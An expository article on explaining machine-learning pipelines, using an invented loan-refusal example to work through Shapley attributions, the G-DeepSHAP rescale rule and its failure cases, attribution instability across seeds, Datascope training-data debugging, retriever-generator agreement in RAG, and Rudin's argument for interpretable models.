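# Explaining machine-learning systems that have many components, random training and several objectives

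## Why three ordinary design choices make a decision hard to explain

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to explain to people why an AI system produced a given output. Some early systems made this easy. MYCIN, a 1970s research prototype for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list the rules behind a diagnosis because people had written them by hand. A machine-learning model has no such list, because it is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights so that the function makes few errors on past examples, and nobody writes down a reason for any single weight.

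Most methods in the field examine how one finished model's inputs affect its output. Many systems in use, however, are pipelines, in which the output of one component, often a trained model, is the input of another. Their weights depend partly on chance, because training needs starting values and random ones are convenient. Developers also train them for several goals at once, since a lending model trained only to avoid defaults, for example, would approve almost no loans. All three design choices can affect the decision on a single loan application.

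### One refused loan

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, describe a bank that predicts loan eligibility from bank statements and a credit score, which is often the output of another predictive model. In a small version with invented numbers, training produces a credit bureau model that starts at 500 points, adds 4 for each thousand of yearly income, subtracts 50 for each missed payment, and subtracts another 20 if income is below 35,000 and there is more than one missed payment. The bank's model divides that score by 10 and adds 2 for each thousand in the applicant's account. The bank lends if the total reaches 60.

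| | Applicant | Reference applicant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly income | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 |
| Bureau's score | 500 | 610 |
| Account balance | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Bank's total | 52 | 67 |
| Decision | refused | granted |

A step-by-step explanation of the refusal would have to give the values each component received, the rule that turned income and missed payments into 500, the rule that turned 500 and the balance into 52, and the cut-off. It would also need a point of comparison, because someone who asks "why 52?" usually wants to know why the score was 52 when other people get 67.

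An explanation must do more than produce the right numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a neural network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. An account of the bank's pipeline could give the correct total for every applicant and still describe steps that no component takes.

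A question about a decision may concern the model, its training or the whole system. "Why did the bank's model turn a score of 500 and a balance of 1,000 into 52?" is about the model. "Why does a missed payment take off 50 points and not 30?" is about training, and the finished rule can't answer it. "Why did this person get no loan?" is about the whole system. Moosbauer (2023), in *Towards explainable automated machine learning*, distinguishes similar levels for software that picks and tunes models automatically. People ask which of a model's inputs matters most or what would have to change for a different result. They ask how a learning algorithm's settings affect accuracy or fairness, and why one automated system outperforms another. The two system levels match only loosely, because Moosbauer's "system" is the software that builds models, whereas the lending system is a chain of models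 in use.

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, argue for system-level explanation of chains of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act. They worry that errors compound along the chain and that agents fail to coordinate, and explaining one model reveals neither problem. The loan pipeline can fail in the same way. Suppose the bank chose its cut-off when the bureau counted a payment as missed after 60 days, and the bureau now counts it as missed after 30. Each component still does what its builders intended, but the bank refuses people it meant to accept.

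### Dividing a result among inputs

Feature attribution, a popular kind of explanation, assigns each input a share of the model's output. Many attribution methods are meant to calculate the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to divide a result among contributors. A contributor's Shapley value is its added effect, averaged over all the orders in which the contributors could join. For a model, the contributors are the inputs, and an input "joins" when the applicant's own value replaces the reference value.

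The bureau's model has two inputs, so there are two orders. Begin with the reference applicant's 610. If income joins first, the score falls to 570, a change of −40; missed payments then take it to 500, a change of −70. If missed payments join first, the score falls to 560, a change of −50, and income then accounts for −60. Averaging gives income (−40 − 60)/2 = −50 and missed payments (−70 − 50)/2 = −60. In symbols, with v(S) for the output when the inputs in S take the applicant's values, the share of input 1 is

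φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})].

The shares add up to −110, the difference between 500 and 610. This property, called efficiency, always holds for Shapley values. Each input gets half of the extra 20-point deduction, which neither triggers alone.

The bank's model is simpler because it is linear: it multiplies each input by a weight and adds. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proves that in a linear model the order of joining makes no difference, and each input's share is its weight times the distance between the input and its average. With the reference applicant as the average, the score gets 0.1 × (500 − 610) = −11 and the balance gets 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. (One step of the proof sets every absent input to its ordinary average, whatever the known inputs are. That is harmless for independent inputs, but it matters for inputs that move together.)

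The same prediction can have different explanations, neither of them wrong, because the choice of reference changes the question. When Chen and colleagues explained a model's mortality prediction for a 74-year-old man by comparing him with the general population, age and sex accounted for much of the result. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer contributed and physical activity mattered far more.

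### What the bank can see

The bank can compute Shapley values of −11 for the credit score and −4 for the balance, so it can tell the applicant that her credit score counted against her most. But it cannot tell her that missed payments lowered that score more than income did, because the calculation would require running the bureau's model on altered inputs, and the bureau does not share its model.

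Chen and colleagues used real credit data to simulate a pipeline of this kind, in which a fraud score and a credit score feed into a bank's model. When they explained the bank's model alone, both scores were among the most important inputs, which would tell a consumer very little. The scores themselves relied on inputs an applicant could recognise. The fraud score relied heavily on the age of the customer's oldest credit account, and the credit score on the time since the last late payment.

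### Same predictions, opposite explanations

Now suppose the bureau had recorded income twice, once from payroll and once from tax returns, and the two figures agreed in every record. If we measure both as the difference from the average in units of 10,000, the applicant's value is −1 on each. A linear model that gives payroll income a weight of 1 and tax income a weight of 0, written (1, 0), makes the same predictions as one with weights (0, 1). So does any other pair of weights that sums to 1. Yet the applicant's attributions are (−1, 0) under the first model and (0, −1) under the second.

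The final pair of weights depends on where training starts. The usual procedure, gradient descent, adjusts each weight in proportion to its input and the current error. Since the two inputs are equal in every record, each step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant. Training ends at (1, 0) if it starts from (0.7, −0.3), and at (0, 1) if it starts from (−0.3, 0.7). Adding more records in which the two inputs are equal would not remove this dependence on the starting point.

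If the payroll company makes a mistake in the applicant's file, the mistake affects the output of the (1, 0) model but not that of the (0, 1) model. So an applicant who wants to know which record to correct needs an explanation of the model in use.

One way to remove the conflict is to change how absent inputs are treated. The calculations so far use the interventional approach, which fills in an absent input without regard to the known ones. The conditional approach infers the absent input from the known ones. Knowing tax income then means knowing payroll income, so either input alone accounts for the full −1, and the shares are (−½, −½) for both models. However, the explanation of the (1, 0) model then gives half the credit to an input that the model multiplies by zero. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) explains that, in general, when inputs are correlated, conditioning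 on one changes the distribution of the others and so shifts the shares. For a person contesting a decision by one particular model, interventional shares seem more useful because they describe what the model uses, whereas conditional shares describe which inputs can be predicted from which in the data.

Exact twins are rare in real data, but near-twins are common. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) describe a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. They write that over 20 retrainings with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance choices in training), income can rank as the top factor about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable attributions. This is a preprint by three independent researchers, and it measures the overall importance of inputs across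 many cases, so the 68% does not translate directly into a share of refusal letters that would change. Attributions can also differ between models that differ in more than their seeds. In the experiments in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, 35.4% of the pairs of models agreed on predictions and disagreed substantially on attributions. Statisticians use the term "Rashomon set" for all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one.

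### Three goals in one set of weights

The bank does not train its model on default risk alone. Its training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, might be

loss = default error − a × profit + b × fairness gap,

where a and b say how much the bank cares about each. Nagireddy, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define a standard fairness gap, the statistical parity difference: the rate of favourable outcomes in the unprivileged group minus the rate in the privileged group. If the bank lends to 40% of applicants in one and 55% in the other, the difference is −0.15, and the loss counts its size.

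At each training step, every weight changes by the sum of the adjustments from all the terms in the training objective. Suppose default risk alone would have given the account balance a weight of 3 per thousand, and the fairness term reduced it to 2 because one group tends to keep smaller balances. The finished model contains only the 2, with no record of the 3 or of the reduction for fairness. A different bank might have reached the same 2 through its profit term, without considering fairness. Feature attribution correctly gives −4 for the applicant's balance in both cases, so she can't learn from it which goal was responsible for the weight.

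Combining goals into one number like this is called scalarisation, and somebody at the bank had to choose a and b beforehand. The training code may still contain those values, even though the model has no separate part for them. How far the goals blend also depends on the stage at which the developers intervene. Nagireddy and colleagues sort fairness methods into those that change the training data, those that change the training process, and those that adjust a finished model's outputs. If a bank adjusts outputs by setting a different cut-off for each group, anyone with access can see its fairness policy by comparing the two cut-offs.

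### Where chance enters

Two runs of the same explanation can differ because of the data sample as well as random training. If the bureau had trained on borrowers from a different year or a different half of its files, the weights would have changed even with the seed fixed. Nagireddy and colleagues report earlier studies in which the effect of fairness methods changed with how the researchers split the data.

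The explanation method can add randomness of its own. An exact Shapley calculation for d inputs needs 2^(d−1) combinations per input, so SHAP, a widely used family of methods, estimates the values, typically by filling in absent inputs from a random sample of reference cases. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a refused loan applicant called Alice. In one run, her top factors were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run, on the same model and application, they were savings, checking account and credit history, even though the model was highly confident in its prediction. On a larger credit dataset, with one type of neural network, the top factor differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. Such differences are most likely when several inputs have nearly equal Shapley values, because a small change in the estimates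 is then enough to reorder the list.

Finally, some systems draw random numbers when they make a decision. One of the fairness methods that Nagireddy and colleagues tested produces a randomised classifier, and another changes a model's outputs with chosen probabilities. Two applicants with identical files can get different answers, and an honest explanation of a refusal has to include the random draw.

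Telling these sources apart requires controlled repetition. Hwang and colleagues use separate seeds for training and for the explainer's reference sample, and vary one while holding the other fixed. The sources also need different remedies. A larger reference sample may make the explanation of a given model more stable, but it does not affect the choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

### Explaining a decision and answering for it

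An explanation answers a question about why something happened. Accountability means that a person or organisation must answer to others for a decision and can face consequences for it. *Follow the Norm* (2026) uses Mark Bovens's definition from research on public administration, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can pose questions and pass judgment. *No One to Blame* (2026) adds, following Maranke Wieringa, that an AI system usually has several actors and several forums, and that an actor may answer for the whole system or only for some aspect of it. In the loan case, the bureau and the bank are both actors, and the applicant, a court and a regulator may each want a different account. With that many contributors, it is hard to say who should answer at all, which is known as "the problem of many hands".

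Explanation and accountability can each exist without the other. Even if the bureau published its full formula, no one would have a duty to reconsider the applicant's case. A bank could reopen every disputed refusal and compensate applicants for its mistakes without knowing why the balance has a weight of 2. In practice, one person is often responsible for both, such as the loan officer in Moosbauer's example who has to say why the company rejected an application. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) calls accountability "conceptually unsettled" and lists explanation after the fact as one of several engineering responses, along with standards, documentation and procedures for assigning responsibility.

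### Four views on what to do

Chen and colleagues argue that a pipeline can be explained if each company explains its own model and passes the shares back to the company before it. Cynthia Rudin, whose 2019 argument Moosbauer reports, wants developers to build systems from models that people can read, because explanations added afterwards often misdescribe what a model computes. Caraker and colleagues, building on Leo Breiman (2001) and Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), want an explanation to cover many equally good models and to report a tie where those models disagree. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) emphasizes provenance records, logs of the data, versions, settings and actors that produced an output, because harm can come from systems that no single actor designed or controlled from end to end.

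## The view that explanations can be carried through the pipeline

In the loan example, the bank knew that the credit score had lost the applicant 11 points, but not how much of that loss came from missed payments. In Chen and colleagues' method, the bank sends those 11 points to the bureau, which divides them between income and missed payments. They called the method DeepSHAP in their 2021 preprint and G-DeepSHAP (Generalized DeepSHAP) in the 2022 journal version.

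### Passing a share back

The arithmetic is shortest when both models are linear. Suppose, with new numbers, that

score = 600 + 2 × income − 40 × missed payments

result = 0.01 × score + 0.1 × balance,

with income and balance in thousands. The applicant's score is 560 and her result is 6.1. The reference person has a score of 720 and a result of 8.2, so the explanation has to account for a gap of −2.1.

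The bank first attributes 0.1 × (5 − 10) = −0.5 to the balance and 0.01 × (560 − 720) = −1.6 to the score. The bureau then splits the −160-point gap in its score into −40 from income and −120 from missed payments. Each point contributes −1.6 / −160 = 0.01 to the bank's result, so income contributes −0.4 and missed payments contribute −1.2.

| Input | Applicant | Reference person | Effect on score | Share of the bank's result |
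| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 40 | 60 | −40 | −0.4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 0 | −120 | −1.2 |
| Balance | 5 | 10 | none | −0.5 |
| Total | | | −160 | −2.1 |

The applicant now knows that her missed payments counted against her three times as much as her income did. The same steps work on the original refusal, where the bureau's shares were −50 for income and −60 for missed payments. The bank had given the bureau's score a share of −11 for a gap of −110 points, so each point contributes 0.1, which gives −5 for income and −6 for missed payments. With −4 for the balance, these add up to the full gap of −15 between the applicant's 52 and the reference applicant's 67.

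### The rule in symbols

Chen and colleagues call the procedure the generalised rescale rule. It extends a rule from DeepLIFT, a 2017 method that passes shares back through the layers of a single neural network, to chains that mix neural networks, decision trees and linear models. Write h₁, …, h_k for the models in the order in which they run, and f_i for the first i of them run in sequence, so that f_k is the whole pipeline. Let xᵉ be the case to explain and xᵇ the baseline, which is the usual word in this literature for a reference case. The rule starts at the last model,

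ψᵏ = φ̂(h_k, xᵉ, xᵇ),

and works backwards, for i = k−1, …, 1:

ψⁱ = φ̂(h_i, xᵉ, xᵇ) (ψⁱ⁺¹ ⊘ (f_i(xᵉ) − f_i(xᵇ))).

Here φ̂ is any attribution method whose shares add up to the change in the model's output. It returns a table with a row for each input of h_i and a column for each output. ⊘ means entry-by-entry division, with a result of 0 whenever the divisor is 0. In the loan example, ψ² is (−1.6, −0.5) and ψ¹ is (−0.4, −1.2, −0.5). Both end in −0.5 because the balance passes through the first stage unchanged.

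The division ensures that the shares at every stage add up to the same total, f_k(xᵉ) − f_k(xᵇ). Each column of the table sums to the change in one output. The rule divides the column by that change and multiplies it by the share that came back from the next model, so the column then sums to that share.

The intermediate shares are useful too. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues fed the mortality predictions of five neural networks into another model. When that model was a logistic regression, the intermediate shares showed that it relied mainly on the two most accurate networks.

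Chen and colleagues prove that the rule gives the exact Shapley values of the whole pipeline if every model in the chain is linear, but their proof overlooks the case where an applicant's score equals the reference person's. For example, an applicant with an income of 80 and one missed payment gains 40 points for the extra income and loses 40 for the missed payment, so her score is 720, the same as the reference person's. The exact shares are +0.4 and −0.4, but the rule's divisor is 0 and it returns 0 for both. Such ties should be rare with a finely graded score and more common with a coarse one.

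### Why many baselines

In practice the method repeats the calculation for a whole set D of baselines and averages the results:

φ(f, xᵉ) = (1/|D|) Σ φ(f, xᵉ, xᵇ), summed over every xᵇ in D.

Chen and colleagues prove that the interventional Shapley value equals this average. Comparing the applicant with one average person gives the same answer only for linear models. Suppose a bank accepts scores of 2 or more, and the two reference people have scores of 0 and 4. If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, an applicant with a score of 3 differs from the first person by 1 and from the second by 0, for an average of ½. The average reference person has a score of 2 and is also accepted, so comparing the applicant with that person gives a difference of 0.

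A single baseline can also leave an input with little or no credit. Chen and colleagues explained a neural network's classification of photographs of a black plane, a black horse and a black ostrich. The dark pixels got very little credit when the baseline was an all-black image, because they hardly differed from it, but they got a large share when the baselines were 1,000 random training images.

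### What the companies have to exchange

Each company keeps its model and sends only shares, but the companies must agree to cooperate and must use the same baselines. The second requirement is demanding because the bureau needs a record of the person the bank compared the applicant with. It has to divide by the difference between the applicant's score and that person's.

The shares also reveal something about each company's model. In the linear example the bureau receives −1.6, knows that its own gap is −160, and can work out the bank's weight of 0.01. The bank gets −0.4 back, and if it knows both incomes from its application forms, it can work out that the bureau adds 2 points per thousand. Each exchange reveals less when the model is nonlinear, but a company that answers thousands of requests would still disclose a good deal. Chen and colleagues claim that the method preserves privacy,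 but it hides the model itself better than what the model computes.

### Tests on health, image and loan data

Chen and colleagues compared their method with three that treat the pipeline as a black box, so one party must be able to run all of it. KernelSHAP and IME estimate Shapley values by sampling. LIME fits a simple linear model to the pipeline's outputs for inputs near the case being explained.

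An ablation test measured the quality of the explanations. The experimenter replaces the inputs that have the largest positive shares with average values and records how far the output falls, then does the same for the inputs with the largest negative shares and records how far it rises. Larger changes count as evidence of a better explanation.

| Data | Chain | Ablation result | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
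| US health surveys | Tree model for mortality, then its error | Close to the best on positive shares, best on negative | About 100 times faster than all three |
| Handwritten digits | Neural network that extracts features, then tree model | Better than KernelSHAP and LIME, similar to IME | About 10 times faster |
| Home-equity loans | Fraud score and credit score, then bank's model | Close to KernelSHAP and IME, much better than LIME | Several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and IME, about 10 times faster than LIME |

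In the health test, the chain ended with the formula for the model's error, so the shares measured how much each input worsened its predictions. Chen and colleagues planted a fault by switching body weight from kilograms to pounds in the survey data from 2011 to 2014, much like the bureau's change to its definition of a missed payment. The weight shares clearly reflected the increased error among people who died. They did not among survivors, because the higher recorded weights made the model predict survival more strongly, which was correct for them.

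The loan test had 22 inputs, three for the fraud score, nine for the credit score and the rest for the bank. One research team trained all three models, so the test doesn't show whether real companies would cooperate. The speeds also depend on settings. In the digit test, Chen and colleagues let each rival method draw 100,000 samples, and with fewer samples those methods would have been faster but less precise.

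The ablation test uses only the order of the shares, which is a limitation that matters for applicants. An explanation can rank the inputs correctly, get the sizes of their shares badly wrong, and still receive a perfect score.

### When a cut-off comes between two models

The rule was exact for the original refusal because the bank's model is linear in the score, so every point changes the output by the same amount. The rule can be wrong when the second model has a cut-off. Suppose the first model adds two inputs, a + b, and the second returns 1 if the sum is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. Let a = 2 and b = 1, with a baseline of 0 for both. The sum rises by 3 and the output by 1, so the rule credits each unit of the sum with 1/3, which gives a 2/3 and b 1/3. But adding a brings the sum up to the cut-off whether it is added first or second, and adding b never changes the output, so the exact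 Shapley values are 1 for a and 0 for b.

The error can be far larger when the inputs move the score in opposite directions. Suppose the bank refuses everyone with a score below 600 and the reference person has 605. An applicant who earns 35,000 more and has two more missed payments has 605 + 70 − 80 = 595. The score drops by 10 points and the decision changes from 1 to 0, so the rule assigns 0.1 to each point, which gives income +7 and missed payments −8. These add up to −1, but no single input can change a yes-or-no decision by more than 1. The exact values are 0 for income and −1 for missed payments, because the missed payments lead to a refusal with or without the extra income.

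Both errors have the same cause. Chen and colleagues describe the original rescale rule as an approximation that treats all the earlier inputs as one block, calculates an exact Shapley value for the block, and splits that value in proportion to what each input added to the score. The RevealCancel variant uses two blocks, one for inputs that raise the score and one for inputs that lower it. It would get the second example right but would not help with a = 2 and b = 1, since both raise the sum. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of blocks.

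The shares also depend on where one model ends and the next begins. If a single company merged the two models in the first example and calculated the shares exactly, b would get 0, although the merged model makes the same decision in every case. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee implementation invariance, the property that models that always give the same outputs get the same explanation.

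A cut-off at the end of a pipeline causes little trouble, because the bank can explain the total that it compares with the cut-off. When the cut-off falls between two models, as when the bureau reports only a risk band or the bank's model treats scores above and below 600 differently, the explanation has to account for the jump it creates. Decision trees consist entirely of such jumps, and the bank's model in the loan test was a collection of 100 small trees. The method still did well in that test, perhaps because adding up many trees and averaging over 100 baselines smooths out the jumps.

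Chen and colleagues accept that the rule is biased, but reply that several other Shapley estimators also give up accuracy for speed and that the tests show the explanations are still useful. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running exact methods to completion or using interpretable models. But neither is feasible where companies keep their models secret, and an approximate explanation may be the only one available.

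That seems right, and an applicant who learns roughly how her missed payments counted is better off than one who learns only that her "credit score" was low. But a loan decision is high-stakes for her, and she can't tell whether the rule has gone badly wrong in her case. The bank could at least screen for the worst errors, since a share of +7 in a decision that runs from 0 to 1 is an obvious warning.

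### Back to the raw training records

The rescale rule stops at the inputs of the first model. If the bureau's model deducts 40 points per missed payment because a clerk recorded old repayments wrongly, the shares will report the 40 points faithfully and give no hint of the clerk. Karlaš, Dao and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over Machine Learning Pipelines*, go back further, to the raw records behind the training data. In their tool, Datascope, the contributors are training records and the result to divide is the model's quality on a set of validation cases. With u(S) for the quality after training on the records S, the value of record t among N records is

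φ(t) = (1/N) Σ [u(S ∪ {t}) − u(S)] / C(N−1, |S|),

summed over every set S that leaves t out, where C(N−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size.

Suppose a model copies the outcome of the most similar past borrower, and the validation case is a woman who repaid her loan. Past borrowers A and B also repaid, but the clerk recorded B, who resembles her more closely, as a defaulter. The prediction is right if the model has only A's record, and wrong if it has only B's or both. Having no records also counts as wrong, so A's value is ½ (1 + 0) = ½. B's value is ½ (0 − 1) = −½, which is negative because of the clerk's mistake.

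Real training code rarely uses raw records unchanged. It may turn one record into several altered copies, or join each borrower's record to a table of regional incomes. Karlaš and colleagues give every raw record a variable that is 1 if the record is present and 0 if it is absent, and they attach to each processed row a formula for the records it needs. A row built from borrower 1 and region 3 has the formula a₁ · r₃, so the row is removed if either record is. The tool can then remove region 3 and work out the resulting training set without rerunning the processing. If a regional figure is wrong, the tool can attribute the effects of every row that used it to that one figure.

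Two approximations make the method fast. The first deals with processing steps that make every row depend on every record, such as subtracting a column's average. Datascope calculates the average once from the full data and keeps it fixed. Karlaš and colleagues examined about 500,000 pipelines from Microsoft users and found that the vast majority fitted their scheme, either directly or with this adjustment. The second approximation replaces the real model with a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts by a vote among the most similar training rows and needs no retraining when a record is removed. For N records, the computing time then grows with N² when each record becomes one row and with N⁴ when the pipeline joins tables. Applying the formula directly would mean evaluating 2^(N−1) sets for each record.

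They tested the tool by planting wrong labels in data that had no human errors and repairing them in order of importance. On US census data, with a tree-based model that predicted income, the nearest-neighbour version took about 1.5 seconds, while random sampling with 100 rounds of retraining took 611 seconds and found the wrong labels about as well. Fairness was harder to improve, and in some datasets fixing labels to raise accuracy did not make the model fairer. When the aim was to reduce the gap in error rates between men and women, recalculating the values after each of 100 batches of repairs worked best.

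The stand-in will sometimes be a poor one. In *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines*, an earlier version of the work, Karlaš, Dao and colleagues (2022) expect this when a model relies on global properties of the data, such as the overall balance of a population. They would then return to sampling, which is orders of magnitude slower. A refused applicant faces a further difficulty, because the values rank records by their effect on accuracy over many cases. The calculation splits by validation case, so a bank could run it for her alone, but it would already have to know the right decision.

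Related work applies these ideas to other parts of the pipeline. *Towards Extending XAI for Full Data Science Pipelines* (Geisler and Binnig, 2024) measures the effect of a single processing step by building variations of the pipeline and comparing which inputs matter to the resulting models. *Scalable Data Debugging for Neighborhood-based Recommendation with Data Shapley Values* (Kersbergen, Sprangers and colleagues, 2025) looks for harmful records in the data behind product recommendations. Neighbourhood-based recommenders already work by finding similar customers or sessions, so a nearest-neighbour calculation suits them better than it suits most models.

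### Retrieval systems and language models

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever selects documents that match a user's question, and a language model (the generator) uses them to write an answer. Carrying shares back through this pipeline is awkward because the output is text and because a cut-off between the two stages lets through only the retriever's few highest-ranked documents.

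In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) explain the retriever and the generator separately, then measure whether the explanations agree. For the retriever they use Integrated Gradients, which tracks how the matching score changes as the text goes from a blank baseline to the actual words. For the generator they remove different combinations of documents, record how likely the model is to still produce its original answer, and estimate a Shapley value for each document.

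Their measure of agreement, WARG, is the retriever's average score for the documents the generator used minus its average score for the others, divided by the largest possible difference. Suppose the retriever gives three documents scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. If the generator used only the first, WARG is 1. If it used only the second, WARG is (0.8 − 0.65) / (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.5. If it used only the third, the formula gives −1.5, which the measure caps at −1.

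Randl and colleagues found that generators often ignored the top-ranked document or relied mainly on a lower-ranked one. In some set-ups, these mismatches affected over 70% of questions. The generators were open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards, and each dataset contributed only 100 or 200 questions, so the rate may be quite different in larger systems. Still, a bank that explained a chatbot's answer by citing the top search result could easily be citing a document the chatbot never used.

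*MaxShapley* (2025) also uses Shapley values to divide credit among source documents in generative search, and *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) does the same for summaries. WARG measures agreement between the components but does not trace the answer all the way back to the question. A user can learn which words of her question helped retrieve the second document and that the generator relied on it, but not how much each word contributed to the answer.

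## The view that systems should be built from parts people can read

Chen and colleagues suggest interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for making this the normal practice. In her terms, a model can be a black box because nobody could follow it, or merely because its owner keeps it secret. The bureau's model in the original loan example is only secret. If the bureau published it, anyone could write out the whole pipeline:

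total = 50 + 0.4 × income − 5 × missed payments + 2 × balance,

minus another 2 if income is below 35 and there is more than one missed payment, with income and balance in thousands. The applicant could check her 52 by hand.

She could also work out what she would need to change, which the Shapley values did not show. A balance of 5,000 would bring her score to exactly 60. One fewer missed payment would bring it only to 59, still a refusal, even though missed payments had the largest Shapley share.

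### What a separate explanation can get wrong

Rudin mainly objects to building a second, simpler model to imitate a black box. If the simpler model matched the black box in every case, nobody would need the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them.

An imitation can also match a system's predictions while computing them differently. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to it, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the linear model may have been behaviourally faithful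 without being explanatorily faithful.

This criticism applies most strongly to methods like LIME. An exact Shapley calculation runs the original model rather than an imitation of it, but reduces the model's behaviour to one number per input. Rudin also objects to explanations that leave out too much. In her example, heat maps showed which parts of a photograph a classifier relied on, and the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

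Complexity also causes ordinary mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) contain at least one. Rudin compares COMPAS with a list of three rules, which predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of true and false positives.

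People did not write those three rules. An algorithm called CORELS found them by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, a rule is included only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. Such problems are computationally hard in general, but CORELS solved this one in under a minute.

Rudin also cites a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. She reports that interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on the data, and one of them won a prize.

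If so, the bureau keeps its formula secret for commercial reasons, since a company that charges for each prediction would lose income if everyone had the formula. Rudin thinks only policy can change this. She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least making companies report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

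### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

FICO's data might have been a lucky case. Rudin's general argument starts from the Rashomon set, the models nearly as accurate as the best one. If the set is large, it probably contains some simple ones.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, prove a version of this under two conditions. A small change in a model's predictions must cause only a small change in its error, and every good complex model must have a simple model close to it. Suppose a bank measures error as the average gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Its best complex model has an error of 0.200, and it counts any model with an error up to 0.220 as good. If a complex model has an error of 0.210 and a simple model's predictions differ from its predictions by 0.005 on average, the simple model's error can't exceed 0.215,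 so it is good too. If the predictions differed by 0.030, the simple model's error could exceed 0.220. A larger set of good models can contain more separate neighbourhoods of this kind, each with its own simple model.

The argument depends mainly on the second condition, and the three researchers admit that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. They also consider an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, 526 simple models are enough for their guarantee to hold with 99% probability. The shares they measured were far smaller. Among decision trees seven levels deep, even a "large" share was around 10⁻³⁷ per cent, and a random sample would need more than 10³⁹ trees to be likely to include a good one. Real simple models are not a random sample, so these figures do not refute the argument,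 but they do mean that it depends on simple models being well spread among the complex ones.

They advise training several standard models first to see whether they perform about equally well. On the datasets with the largest shares of good trees, five common algorithms performed within about 5% of one another. A 5% gap can matter to a lender, but a bank whose simplest model performs nearly as well as its most complicated one has good reason to keep looking for a readable model.

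### Why noisy data favour simple models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) trace large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning outcomes that the inputs can't fully predict. For example, a careful borrower may lose her job and default. If a rule gets 10% of loans wrong and chance events then reverse 20% of the outcomes, its error rate e becomes 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and the variance of a single error, e(1 − e), rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.

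With more variance, past loans are a less reliable guide to future ones, and a complicated model is more likely to fit chance patterns in the past data. An analyst who tests models on held-out loans will notice this and switch to simpler models. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell. Across 19 datasets, they also found that a larger fraction of models performed well in simpler model classes than in more complex ones.

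In that last result, "good" only means close to the best model in the same class, so even a class of very crude models could consist almost entirely of "good" ones. The evidence that simple models can compete with complex ones comes instead from the held-out tests. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), Rudin and her co-authors describe the link between large sets and simple, accurate models only as a correlation.

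Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the claim to noisy problems. She accepts that enormously complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks. Image labels, for example, have little noise, because a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. Besides linear models, she counts optimised decision trees and additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input, as "simple", as long as the whole model fits on a sheet of paper.

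### What recent comparisons found

Loan defaults are noisy and banks keep their data in tables, so lending is the kind of problem where her argument should hold. Recent results mostly support it. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) compares a black-box model for tabular data to versions that predict from explicit weights on known cases. Over 55 datasets, the versions with visible weights averaged between 82.79% and 82.88% accuracy, against 83.33% for the best related black box, and the differences were not statistically significant. In these versions, a neural network still computes how similar two cases are. The bank could show the applicant which past borrowers most influenced her prediction, but not why the network treated them as similar to her.

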